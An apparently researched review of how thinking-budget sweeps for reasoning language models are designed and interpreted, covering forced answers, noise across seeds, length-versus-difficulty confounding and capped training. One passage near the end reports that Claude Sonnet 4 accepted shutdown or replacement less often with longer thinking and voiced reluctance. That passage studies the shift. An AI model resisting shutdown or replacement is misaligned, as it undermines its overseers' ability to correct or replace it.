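Forced-answer runs give a better estimate of what the model could have answered. When a trace reaches the budget, budget forcing closes it and the model gets a short window to reply. Zavidnyi and colleagues allowed 120 tokens for the reply on AIME, 16 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and 1,024 on LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems with hidden tests). The table gives the starting Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy with ordinary truncation and then with forced answers, at the same total number of tokens.

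| Thinking budget | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.6 → 9.4% | 4.0 → 60.3% | 5.3 → 19.8% |
| 8k | 5.6 → 21.7% | 31.3 → 66.8% | 19.6 → 29.5% |
| 16k | 34.4 → 45.6% | 69.5 → 75.8% | 28.8 → 36.4% |
| 32k | 65.0 → 69.4% | 78.1 → 77.3% | 42.7 → 48.4% |

At 4k tokens, the model usually had an answer to the science questions but hadn't stopped to give it. Some of the 60.3% accuracy comes from guessing, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the model knew the answer to a share $q$ of questions and guessed the rest, then $q + (1-q)/4 = 0.603$, which makes $q$ about 47%. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers and a guess is almost never right, forcing an answer at 4k recovered only 9 points, so the model mostly did need more thinking there.

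Forced answers also help explain what training achieved. With a 4k budget, the Qwen model trained under a 4k cap scored 67.2% on GPQA, 63 points more than the starting model. But the starting model came within 7 points of the trained model when forced to answer, so most of that gain came from finishing in time. On AIME, forced answers only reduced the trained model's lead at 4k from 35 points to about 26.

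Forced answers are best applied to the same saved traces that supply the ordinary scores. For Gemma4-E2B on GPQA at a 4k budget, accuracy was 40.6% in the ordinary runs and 37.5% in the runs with forced answers, while the mean length rose from 1.64k to 2.88k tokens. Forcing should have changed almost nothing, because only 0.17% of the ordinary traces were truncated at that budget. Some other difference between the two sets of runs probably explains the drop.

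### How many repeats are enough

AIME has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points when a model answers one year's questions once. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested three models once at each budget, with random sampling turned off. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% at 6,000 thinking tokens, 53.3% at 10,000, 73.3% at 20,000 and 66.7% at 24,000. The drop from 20,000 to 24,000 tokens is only two questions, too few to show that longer thinking starts to hurt accuracy there. The overall rise from 23.3% with no thinking is much more reliable.

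Turning off random sampling doesn't remove this noise. Verma found that switching between two programs for computing attention changed Qwen3-8B's text on more than half of the prompts, even though the model always picked its most probable token. Repeated runs with the same program differed on fewer than 1%. The serving software should therefore stay the same throughout a sweep.

More attempts per question make each score steadier. The starting Qwen3.5-4B scored 38.9% on AIME at 16k with three attempts per question and 34.2% with sixteen. Even with sixteen attempts, the 95% confidence intervals were around ±10 points because the test had only 60 questions (from 2024 and 2025), and more attempts can't make up for having so few.

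When two models answer the same questions, it usually helps to compare them question by question. If $d_i$ is the trained model's accuracy on question $i$ minus the starting model's, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{sd}(d_1, \dots, d_n)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If both models find the same questions hard, that shared difficulty cancels out in the differences.

Evaluating a training method also requires several training runs with different random seeds. Three runs of the same recipe, with Qwen3.5-4B and a 4k cap, scored 46.7%, 46.1% and 51.7% on AIME at the largest budget. The choice of seed could easily explain a 5-point difference between two recipes, but not a 30-point one.

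Finally, researchers should report how the model spent its tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between continuing a single trace, sampling several answers and voting, and searching over partial answers. These methods can use the same number of tokens but fail in different ways, so accuracy figures are hard to compare when only the token budget is reported.

### Three small models trained under a cap

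The budget internalization study by Zavidnyi and colleagues is the most complete example of such a sweep. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of competition math problems. They used two caps per model and three training seeds per cap, for a total of 18 runs of up to 300 steps.

The table shows the trained model's accuracy minus the starting model's, in percentage points. The AIME figures are averages over the three seeds. The GPQA and LiveCodeBench figures come from single runs.

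| Model and cap | AIME, budget equal to the cap | AIME, largest budget | GPQA, largest budget | LiveCodeBench, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4k | +34.8 | −30.2 | −9.1 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 | −1.3 | −5.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 | +1.0 | −9.0 |
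| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 | +4.0 | −4.2 |

The largest budget was 64k for Qwen and 16k for Gemma on every test. For Nemotron it was 16k on AIME and 64k on the other two tests. The paper's introduction gives different ranges for AIME, with gains of 11.7 to 46.7 points at the cap and losses of 17.2 to 35.0 points at the largest budget. The three-seed averages are more reliable because they don't depend on a single run.

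In all 18 runs, the trained model was ahead on AIME at small budgets and behind at large ones. The researchers had picked each run's checkpoint by its accuracy at the training cap, which might have favoured checkpoints that did well there and poorly elsewhere. But the final checkpoints showed the same pattern.

The trained models mostly left the extra budget unused. With 64k tokens available on AIME, the two trained Qwen versions used on average less than a quarter of the starting model's 27.3k. With 16k available, Nemotron used 6.1k before training, 1.0k after training with a 1k cap, and 2.0k after training with a 2k cap. These results show that the models had stopped thinking at length, which substantially lowered their accuracy on AIME. They don't show that longer thinking made answers worse.

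The Qwen model with the 4k cap improved a little beyond that cap, from 35.9% at 4k to 47.6% at 16k, and then levelled off at 48.2%. *Reasoning Cache* defines extrapolation by comparing a model only with itself, so by its definition this model extrapolates. But over the same range, the starting model went from 1.1% to 78.3%. Without the starting model's results, an evaluator might well have called this a success.

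Accuracy at budgets below the training cap matters too. The version trained with an 8k cap scored 50.2% at 8k, 24.3% at 4k and 1.3% at 2k. The version trained with a 4k cap did better at the two smaller budgets, scoring 35.9% at 4k and 17.2% at 2k. The versions differed only in their caps, so the cap must have caused the difference between their accuracy curves. This is good evidence that a cap shapes how a model uses its budget. It doesn't show that the model reasons badly at unfamiliar lengths, because the model rarely reaches them.

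Training instead on 15,000 puzzles from 104 automatic generators, with one seed per model, had much the same effect. On AIME, Qwen gained 31.1 points at its 4k cap and lost 25.0 at 64k. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its 2k cap but lost 10.6 at 16k. Testing Nemotron only at 2k would have suggested that the training had little effect.

### A worked example with an 8k cap

The study also gives more precise AIME scores for a single Qwen3.5-4B run with an 8k cap, based on sixteen attempts per question.

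| Budget | Starting model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 9.2% | 50.4% | +41.2 |
| 16k | 34.2% | 56.5% | +22.3 |
| 32k | 65.4% | 56.5% | −8.9 |
| 64k | 78.8% | 56.5% | −22.3 |

Someone who tested only at 8k tokens would find that training had raised accuracy more than fivefold, and would probably recommend the trained model for every purpose. It is the right choice for a user with an 8k budget, but at 64k it scores 22 points lower than the original model.

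The curves cross between 16k and 32k tokens. If the starting model's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget in that range, it reaches 56.5% after gaining 22.3 of the 31.2 points, or 71% of the way. That puts the crossing at about $16\text{k} \times 2^{0.71}$, or 27,000 tokens. Anyone with the saved traces could compute $A(B)$ at any length instead of interpolating.

This estimate is rough because the 8.9-point difference observed at 32k is within its margin of error, which is about ±14 points if the two models' confidence intervals are treated as independent. The differences at 16k and 64k are well outside their margins, so we can place the crossing between those budgets with some confidence. A question-by-question comparison would probably narrow that range.

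An evaluator who had only the 8k results could have seen from the truncation rates that the limit might be understating the starting model's accuracy. In the study, 95% of the starting model's attempts ran past 8k, compared with 33% of the trained model's. The starting model gained 69.6 points between 8k and 64k, so about 73% of its overrunning attempts went on to reach a correct answer. The trained model gained 6.1 points, or about 18% of its overrunning attempts. These percentages are approximate because the truncation rates come from a smaller sample. Part of the difference arises because the trained model had already finished the easier questions by 8k. None of its attempts were still running by 16k, so its accuracy could not rise any further.

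Some studies reduce a sweep to a single number. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest one at which a model reaches 95% of its unlimited accuracy and stays there at all larger budgets. With the 64k score as the unlimited accuracy, the trained model in this example needs 16k and the starting model needs 64k. The trained model is more efficient in one sense, but it also has a much lower accuracy to reach, so the minimum sufficient budget is only useful alongside the unlimited accuracy.

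### Smaller losses on science and code

The cap reduced accuracy less outside mathematics. With the 8k cap, Qwen scored 2.2 points below the starting model on GPQA at 64k, and its mean output fell from 11.2k tokens to 4.6k. On LiveCodeBench it scored 1.0 point below, and its mean output fell from 38.3k tokens to 8.3k. Nemotron scored slightly above its starting model on GPQA. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less extended reasoning, so the starting model uses many tokens unnecessarily. If so, a tight cap could reduce token use on these tasks with little loss of accuracy.

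The GPQA results fit this explanation well. With a 32k budget, the starting Qwen model finished almost every attempt and scored 78.1%. Doubling the budget added 0.2 points.

The LiveCodeBench result is less convincing. At 64k, 45% of the starting model's attempts were still unfinished, so the limit lowered its score, which was 44.4%. With forced answers it scored 54.3%. The model with the 8k cap scored 43.4%, and forcing could hardly have helped it, since it finished every attempt. With forced answers, then, training lowered accuracy by about 11 points, compared with 1 point in the headline figure. The trained model still used about a quarter as many tokens, and many users would accept that trade-off.

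### Making the trained model continue

If a capped model has merely learned to stop too soon, making it continue might restore its accuracy. The researchers tested this on the Qwen model with the 4k cap. They used budget forcing, adding "Wait" up to four times per attempt to keep the model thinking, with a 64k limit.

At 64k, this left accuracy unchanged on AIME and raised it by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. At 4k, it lowered accuracy by 36.1 points on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA, probably because the extra text pushed the final answer past the limit. The paper concludes that training has compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching it to stop early.

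The experiment rules out the possibility that the capped model was usually a short check away from the right answer. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do with a much longer trace. The four continuations added only 2.6k to 2.7k tokens on average, so an AIME attempt grew from about 5k tokens to under 8k, while the starting model used 27k. In the paper's printed example, the model has already found the answer and uses the extra tokens to confirm it repeatedly. The experiment also didn't test forced continuation on the starting model. If "Wait" didn't help that model either, the method might be at fault. The capped model may have lost the ability to reason at length, or it may still have that ability and "Wait" may be a poor way to bring it out.

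### Sweeps of other models

Setlur and colleagues found almost no gain between 16k and 32k tokens in a survey of ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including several distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 16 attempts at each AIME 2025 question with a limit of about 32k tokens, then truncated the saved responses to test smaller budgets. They estimate that the 32k limit was 1.5 to 2 times the length each model trained on. Nearly every model improved up to 16k and then levelled off. The exception, MiniMath-R1-1.5B, did not improve even up to 16k, which they blame on fine-tuning with only small mathematics problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning did not benefit noticeably more from the extra budget than one trained only on collected traces.

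Not all small open models plateau at 16k anymore, so that plateau shouldn't be treated as a limit on what long thinking can do for competition mathematics. On the 2024 and 2025 papers together, the starting Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 38.9% at 16k to 65.6% at 32k and 78.3% at 64k. Its developer may have trained it on much longer outputs, in which case 64k is within its trained range and the result isn't evidence about extrapolation.

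*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) divides models into those that benefit from long traces on hard questions and those that do better with short ones. It links the second group to GRPO and similar algorithms, and places Qwen3 in the first group as a model trained with a different algorithm. But Alibaba's technical report says that the largest Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO in its reasoning stage, so the algorithm alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Zavidnyi and colleagues changed the accuracy curve by changing the length cap while keeping the algorithm the same, and their further experiments suggest that the effect comes from the treatment of truncated attempts.

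*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) covers much larger models, including Hunyuan3 with 295 billion parameters, Qwen-3.6-Plus and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It compares simulated budgets of 1k to 32k tokens with a 256k baseline on four mathematics benchmarks. Tighter budgets lowered accuracy substantially, but much more for some models than others. Models that normally wrote short traces tended to lose the least accuracy, rather than those with the highest unlimited accuracy. A model's usual trace length therefore matters as well as its best score when choosing one for a tight budget. Because the study compares different finished models, it can't show whether a training cap lowered the highest accuracy any of them could reach.

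Sweeps of the thinking budget on other tasks often show very little effect on accuracy. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested four model families, including GPT-5-4 and Claude Sonnet 4, on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5-4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across the four families. These budgets are short by current standards, so the plateau may reflect easy questions more than any limit on the models.

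*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on questions that depend on knowing facts, and its title states its conclusion. It varied thinking length with effort settings for models such as GPT-5 and o4-mini, and by repeatedly inserting "Wait" for Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek models. Comparing low with high effort requires knowing how many tokens each level actually used and what the token limit was. The study gave gpt-oss-20b 20,000 tokens, while *Reasoning Cache* gave gpt-oss 64,000 at high effort, so some of the first study's high-effort attempts may have been cut off.

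*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) is one of the sweeps in which accuracy eventually falls. On mathematics problems graded by difficulty, R1-32B at first gained about 3.2 points of accuracy per 500 tokens, but beyond 12k tokens extra thinking lowered its accuracy. Accuracy peaked at around 1.5k tokens on the easiest problems and kept improving up to about 8k on the hardest, which suggests that the effect of extra thinking also depends on difficulty. The study made the model answer when it reached the budget and added "Wait" when it tried to stop sooner, so the decline may be due to the extra length or to the interruption.

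These results don't settle whether large models internalize their caps. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested models with four to five billion active parameters, used only GRPO and its variants for reinforcement learning, and trained with several seeds only for the main mathematics runs scored on AIME. Their caps also cut off most of the starting models' AIME attempts. A cap that few attempts reach in a production run would put much less pressure on the model to be brief and might have a far smaller effect. Developers could check this on their own models with the sweep described here, but outsiders can't do so for closed models such as Gemini 3 Flash, because neither the training cap nor the starting model is public.

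## Separating the effect of length from the effect of difficulty

Many studies use traces that a model has already written, rather than running a budget sweep, and usually find that the longer ones are correct less often. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-8B on three datasets, but it also finds that the model writes more on harder problems. The model's wrong answers would therefore tend to have longer traces even if thinking longer did no harm.

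Confusion can have the same effect across runs on a single question. A model may solve a problem in a few hundred tokens in one run, but in another misread a condition, run into contradictions, and write several thousand tokens trying to resolve them. Length and error are then confounded, because the misreading causes both the long trace and the wrong answer.

### An example in which length has no effect

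Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, regardless of trace length. It makes 100 attempts at each kind, and most of the easy attempts are short while most of the hard ones are long.

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) |
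| All questions | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 42 of 100 right (42%) |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that long thinking costs 36 points. Within each kind of question it costs nothing.

Separating easy questions from hard ones doesn't remove the effect of confusion, which can vary between runs on the same question. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times, and the length of a run has no effect on its accuracy. In 60 runs the model understands the question and is right 80% of the time. In the other 40 it is confused and is right 20% of the time. If 50 runs in the first group and 10 in the second are short, the short runs have 42 right answers out of 60 (70%), and the long runs have 14 out of 40 (35%). The long runs are half as accurate as the short ones, although making every run twice as long would leave the overall accuracy at 56%.

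To measure the effect of length, an evaluator needs thinking length to vary for reasons other than the question's difficulty or the model's confusion. Researchers have compared different questions, ranked repeated runs of one question by length, asked for or forced longer traces, and cut existing traces short. These designs differ a lot in how well they meet that requirement.

### Comparing different questions

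The simplest design sorts all the traces by length and computes the accuracy of each group. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Know When to Stop*, using a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 32 attempts at each of 30 AIME questions. They divided the 960 traces into five groups by word count, and accuracy dropped sharply from the shortest group to the longest. They take this to confirm that the extra computation is largely unproductive. But each group mixes traces from different questions, and the longest traces presumably come mostly from the hardest ones, so we would see the same kind of drop in the invented table.

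Truncation can add to the problem, because attempts that hit the output limit are among the longest in the data and usually score zero.

Sorting the questions by difficulty first only partly separates the effects of length and difficulty, because questions that look equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for the model. The model's success rate on each question over many runs is a better measure of difficulty.

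Lee and colleagues also compared right and wrong traces within each length group. The wrong ones contained more repeated calculations of the same numbers and, to a lesser extent, more self-contradictions. Explicit changes of approach were over four times as common in wrong traces, but this count isn't adjusted for length, so the difference is partly due to wrong traces being longer.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) holds the question, the model and the length fixed. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, wrong traces had about 0.4 more hedging phrases per 1,000 characters than right ones, but repetition didn't clearly differ. On another reasoning task, wrong traces repeated themselves more, but hedging didn't clearly differ. Two traces of the same length on the same question can therefore differ in ways that predict whether the answer is right, though these differences vary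 by task, so length is at best a rough indicator of what goes wrong.

### Ranking repeated runs of one question

Comparing responses to the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation. *Re²* (2026), a study of a training method, sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer responses were less accurate even within individual problems. Confusion could still explain this, and the study's other experiment supports that explanation. In it, the model continued from the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of wrong responses. The more of a wrong response the model was given, the further its accuracy fell below that of a fresh start. For most of the wrong responses, the first 20% alone caused a significant drop.

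This suggests that the damage usually comes early and most of the length comes later. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group of openings from correct responses, because part of the drop could come from continuing any partial trace.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each trace's length with the average length of the correct traces for the same question, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model solved some of the time, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at nearly all lengths, and stayed low on the hardest ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because accuracy can't vary with length on a question the model never solves.

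The peak may also be partly an artefact of measuring length relative to the correct traces alone. If a question has only two correct traces, each is always 0.71 standard deviations from their mean, so any trace further out must be wrong. Measuring length relative to all the traces for a question, right and wrong, would avoid this.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, also tried to control for the model's confusion. They sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and looked for pairs of runs that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. A language model judged whether the plans matched, using versions with the numbers masked. In Qwen3-4B's raw data, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. In pairs with matching plans, the relationship disappeared. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics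 problems, the longer run was 0.5 points less accurate on average across 13 independently trained reasoning models, with a confidence interval from about −1 point to zero. For DeepSeek's distilled models, the longer run was 1.9 points more accurate. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the plans instead, the differences were −0.7 and +3.2 points.

The DeepSeek models' longer runs won more often when the extra tokens included checks of the answer. Restating and elaborating didn't predict whether the longer run in a pair won.

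This is the best evidence that the usual correlation between length and error is largely spurious. But requiring the same plan excludes runs in which the model changed its plan, and long thinking may be harmful because it gives the model more chances to abandon a good approach. The result shows that writing more while following a fixed approach is mostly harmless, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a model uses the extra length to look for another approach.

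### Asking for or forcing a longer trace

If the evaluator assigns the thinking length, it doesn't depend on how hard the question is or how confused the model gets. Each budget applies to every question, so the mix of easy and hard questions, and of clear and confused runs, should be the same at each budget. To keep this balance, the analysis has to average all the runs at a given budget, including those that didn't keep to it. Grouping runs by the number of tokens they actually used would let difficulty and confusion affect the comparison again.

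Accuracy often stays flat as thinking gets longer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, raising the effort setting made o4-mini think more than eight times as long with almost no change in accuracy. The Gemini 2.5 models did improve by more than 6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when the thinking budget went from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The paper's explanation for such gains is that the models couldn't finish their reasoning within the smaller budget.

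This design is weak because the evaluator changes more than the length. An instruction to think for 16,000 tokens is part of the prompt, so it may affect how the model approaches the question. Inserting "Wait" suggests to the model that something is wrong with its answer. Even mild interventions can produce text that the model would not have written. In a pilot, Wang and Reid checked 335 wordier rewrites of traces against what the model would have produced, and in every case the first token failed the check, even when the same model had written the rewrite under a different prompt.

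If a model does poorly after being forced to keep thinking, the cause could be the length or the forcing itself. The capped Qwen model, which did not improve on AIME when "Wait" was added repeatedly, is one example.

### Cutting traces at random points

The remaining design leaves the trace as the model wrote it. The evaluator picks a random point, closes the trace there and forces an answer. Repeating this at many points shows how the answer changes as the trace grows. Because the cut points are random, they don't depend on how confused the model is.

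Accuracy has to be measured on the same set of traces at every length, and it is easy to bring the confounding back by accidentally changing the set. In a hypothetical set of 100 traces, 60 end before 4,000 tokens, with 54 right answers. The other 40 continue to 8,000 tokens. They would give 16 right answers if forced to answer at 4,000 tokens, and they give 20 at 8,000. If the finished traces keep their answers, accuracy over all 100 traces rises from 70% at 4,000 tokens to 74% at 8,000. If the evaluator counts only the 40 longer traces at 8,000 tokens, accuracy would appear to fall from 70% to 50%.

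The method also can't show what happens beyond the point where the model stopped by itself. It makes early points look worse than they should, because a cut in the middle of a calculation may prevent the model from giving an answer it was about to reach.

Some traces include provisional answers, which give similar information without cutting the trace short. Lee and colleagues use the term "answer drift" for a trace that states the right answer at some point and ends with a wrong one. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) points to earlier examples from DeepSeek-R1, in which a failed check led the model away from a correct answer and into a longer, incorrect line of reasoning. In such a trace, the later thinking clearly did harm. But counting only these traces overstates the harm, because others go from wrong to right. Further thinking lowers accuracy only when more answers change from right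 to wrong than from wrong to right.

### The inverse scaling study

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) uses both ranking and requested budgets on the same tasks, so the two designs can be compared. "Inverse scaling" here means that accuracy falls as thinking gets longer. The researchers built their tasks to elicit this effect, and longer thinking did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests such as GSM8K. The results therefore show that the effect exists, but not how common it is.

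They used four main kinds of task:

- Misleading Math asks a trivial counting question surrounded by irrelevant numbers. In one example, the user has an apple and an orange, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and the question is how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. There are 2,500 questions, with one to five distractors each.
- Misleading Python is the same, except that the distractors are pieces of code.
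- Grades Regression asks the model to predict a student's grade from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. It covers 500 students, with zero, eight or sixteen solved examples in the prompt.
- Zebra Puzzles are 200 logic puzzles in which the model has to work out who has which property from a list of clues.

In the "controlled" setup, the prompt for Claude and the open models included a token budget and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the low, medium and high effort settings. They ran each condition three times and averaged all the runs with the same requested budget. In the "natural" setup, the prompt didn't mention length. The researchers sampled five responses per question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and computed the accuracy at each rank.

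The table summarises the results for nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Controlled: longer budgets requested | Natural: longer runs of the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Claude models fall; o3-mini and o3 stay near perfect; o4-mini, Qwen3 and QwQ rise; R1 has no clear trend | Claude models, o4-mini and all the open models fall; o3-mini and o3 stay near perfect |
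| Misleading Python | Claude models fall; OpenAI models rise; QwQ and R1 are flat | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fall; the others are mostly flat or noisy |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 get worse; Qwen3 improves; the others are noisy | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini get worse; the others are flat or noisy |
| Grades, with examples | Only o3-mini gets worse | Only o3-mini gets worse |
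| Zebra Puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini mostly rise; the others are mostly noisy | All nine fall |

Zebra Puzzles show most clearly why the design matters. All nine models did worse on their longer natural runs. If length itself were responsible, requesting more thinking should have hurt them too, but it helped several of them. The study attributes the difference to models being more prone to unfocused exploration when they have no explicit budget. But confusion would explain the traces just as well. By the study's description, the models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest traces, while the longest were full of second-guessing and attempts to resolve contradictions.

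The same problem applies to the study's most dramatic result, in which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Misleading Math with five distractors fell from 70% on its shortest runs to 30% on its longest. This fall appeared only in the natural setup, and accuracy on the invented question above fell almost as far, from 70% to 35%, even though length had no effect. However, the requested budgets only modestly changed how much the models wrote, so the controlled setup may have missed harm that occurs only in very long traces.

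The results for Claude are harder to attribute to difficulty, because Opus 4's accuracy on Misleading Math declined in both the natural and controlled setups. It fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% as thinking got longer, and to about 80% with Python distractors and requested budgets. In the controlled setup, each point averages all runs with the same requested budget, so confused runs count towards every point. The common objection that confused runs are both longer and more often wrong, even under a fixed budget, therefore applies only to the natural setup.

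The insistent prompt is a more plausible cause. A model that has to fill thousands of tokens on a question about two fruits has little to write about except the distractors. The researchers checked this with a third prompt that gave a budget but said the model didn't need to use it all. The Claude models still declined on Misleading Math, though Opus 4's drop on Misleading Python was smaller. Claude's zero-thinking results came from a different prompt with thinking turned off, so a decline measured from there includes the effect of turning thinking on.

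Some failures depended on the model recognising a familiar problem. The researchers made trivial questions resemble famous paradoxes. For example, one question mentioned the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. With requested budgets, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

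The study also asked models 953 questions about being shut down or replaced. As thinking got longer, the share of answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at around 71–72% for R1. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference when it answered without thinking, but with long thinking it often expressed reluctance while questioning whether the feeling was real or simulated.

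A 13-point drop over that many questions is unlikely to be sampling noise. But the researchers highlighted this task because its trend was clear, and most of the other 14 safety tasks showed flat or noisy results. The drop is good evidence that a model's stated attitudes can depend on its thinking budget, but it doesn't support a general claim that longer thinking makes models less safe.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking design on other tests. Without distractors, longer runs were less accurate on questions about social bias and on a set of difficult reasoning problems, but more accurate on questions that combine several facts and on simulated customer service. When the researchers added distractors, longer runs were less accurate on every test and for every model. This confirms that distractors matter, but we can't tell from ranking whether they lower accuracy by making runs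 longer or by confusing the model, which then writes more. Repeating the controlled setup on this year's Claude models would help, since the strongest evidence of harm came from Claude.

### Whether the lengths were unfamiliar

Even if longer thinking did harm Claude's answers, those lengths may not have been unfamiliar to it. The inverse scaling study allowed up to about 16,000 thinking tokens, about half the cap in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, so these lengths were within R1's overall training range. Anthropic hasn't published the corresponding figures for Claude.

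The lengths were probably rare for questions this easy. In DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, for example, the traces for simple sums were only a few sentences long. The models may therefore have gone wrong because they had almost never seen a long trace about a trivial question, but the study doesn't test this.

The grades task is some evidence that unfamiliar length alone isn't enough to make predictions worse. With no examples in the prompt, longer thinking shifted Opus 4's predictions away from study hours, which have a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and towards sleep and stress. With solved examples in the prompt, nearly all the models could think for longer without getting worse. Long thinking about a student's grade was presumably just as rare in training in both cases, so its rarity can't explain the difference. Having something useful to think about seems to matter more.

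A developer could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with some long traces on easy questions and one without, and then requesting long thinking from both. The long traces would have to be about questions without distractors, because otherwise the model might learn to ignore distractors, and we couldn't attribute any improvement to familiarity with the length.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) gives indirect evidence for the familiarity explanation. It divided each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. The accuracy of a distilled 7-billion-parameter version fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which normally writes very long traces, scored 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its peak. The study suggests that unusually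 long traces indicate a problem in R1 but are within the expected range for Qwen3.

However, the groups mix questions of different difficulty, so a model that can solve the hardest questions will have a flatter curve regardless of how it was trained. The longest tenth of a model's traces is also equally unusual for every model by definition. To support the familiarity explanation, the comparison would need lengths from the training logs and repeated runs of the same questions.

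### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used budget forcing to make three small distilled DeepSeek models keep thinking. In one set of runs on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME followed a similar pattern.

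The researchers produced the points on these curves below a model's normal length by limiting its thinking, and the points above it by adding "Wait". Some of the rise may therefore come from letting the model finish, and some of the fall from repeatedly telling it to reconsider.

They explain the shape by variance. Picture answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance $v_m$, and the reward is another bell curve, with variance $v_r$. If the two centres are a distance $d$ apart and $V = v_m + v_r$, the expected reward is

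$$R = \frac{e^{-d^2/(2V)}}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}$$

If the model's answers are centred in the wrong place, spreading them out helps at first because a few land near the right answer. Spreading them further puts most of them too far away. With $v_r = 1$ and $d = 3$, the expected reward is 0.004 when the answers don't vary. It peaks at 0.081 when $v_m = 8$ and falls to 0.038 when $v_m = 99$. If the answers are already centred on the right one, any spreading lowers the reward. On this account, extra thinking only spreads out the answers, so the early improvement doesn't come from better reasoning.

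To test this, they sampled several answers from the smallest model after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers are more varied. Entropy rose gently at first, then steeply once accuracy was falling. That fits the explanation, but it also fits a model whose checking gets worse with length, since a model that goes from mostly right to mostly wrong usually gives more varied answers.

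Checking the most common answer would be a better test. In the bell-curve model, the spread changes but the centre doesn't, so the most common answer should never improve. If it becomes correct on more questions as thinking grows from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then the extra thinking fixed mistakes.

### Short traces on the hardest puzzles

Reasoning models sometimes produce shorter traces on harder problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested them on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. As the puzzles grew, the traces got longer until around the point where accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. They then got shorter, although most models were well below their token limits. Trace length fell most for o3-mini and less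 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This can reverse the usual confounding. If we add to the invented table 100 attempts at impossible puzzles, all short and all wrong, the accuracy of short traces falls from 78% to 39%. Long traces, at 42%, now look slightly better, even though length still has no effect. So the direction of a pooled correlation can depend on how many impossible questions the test includes.

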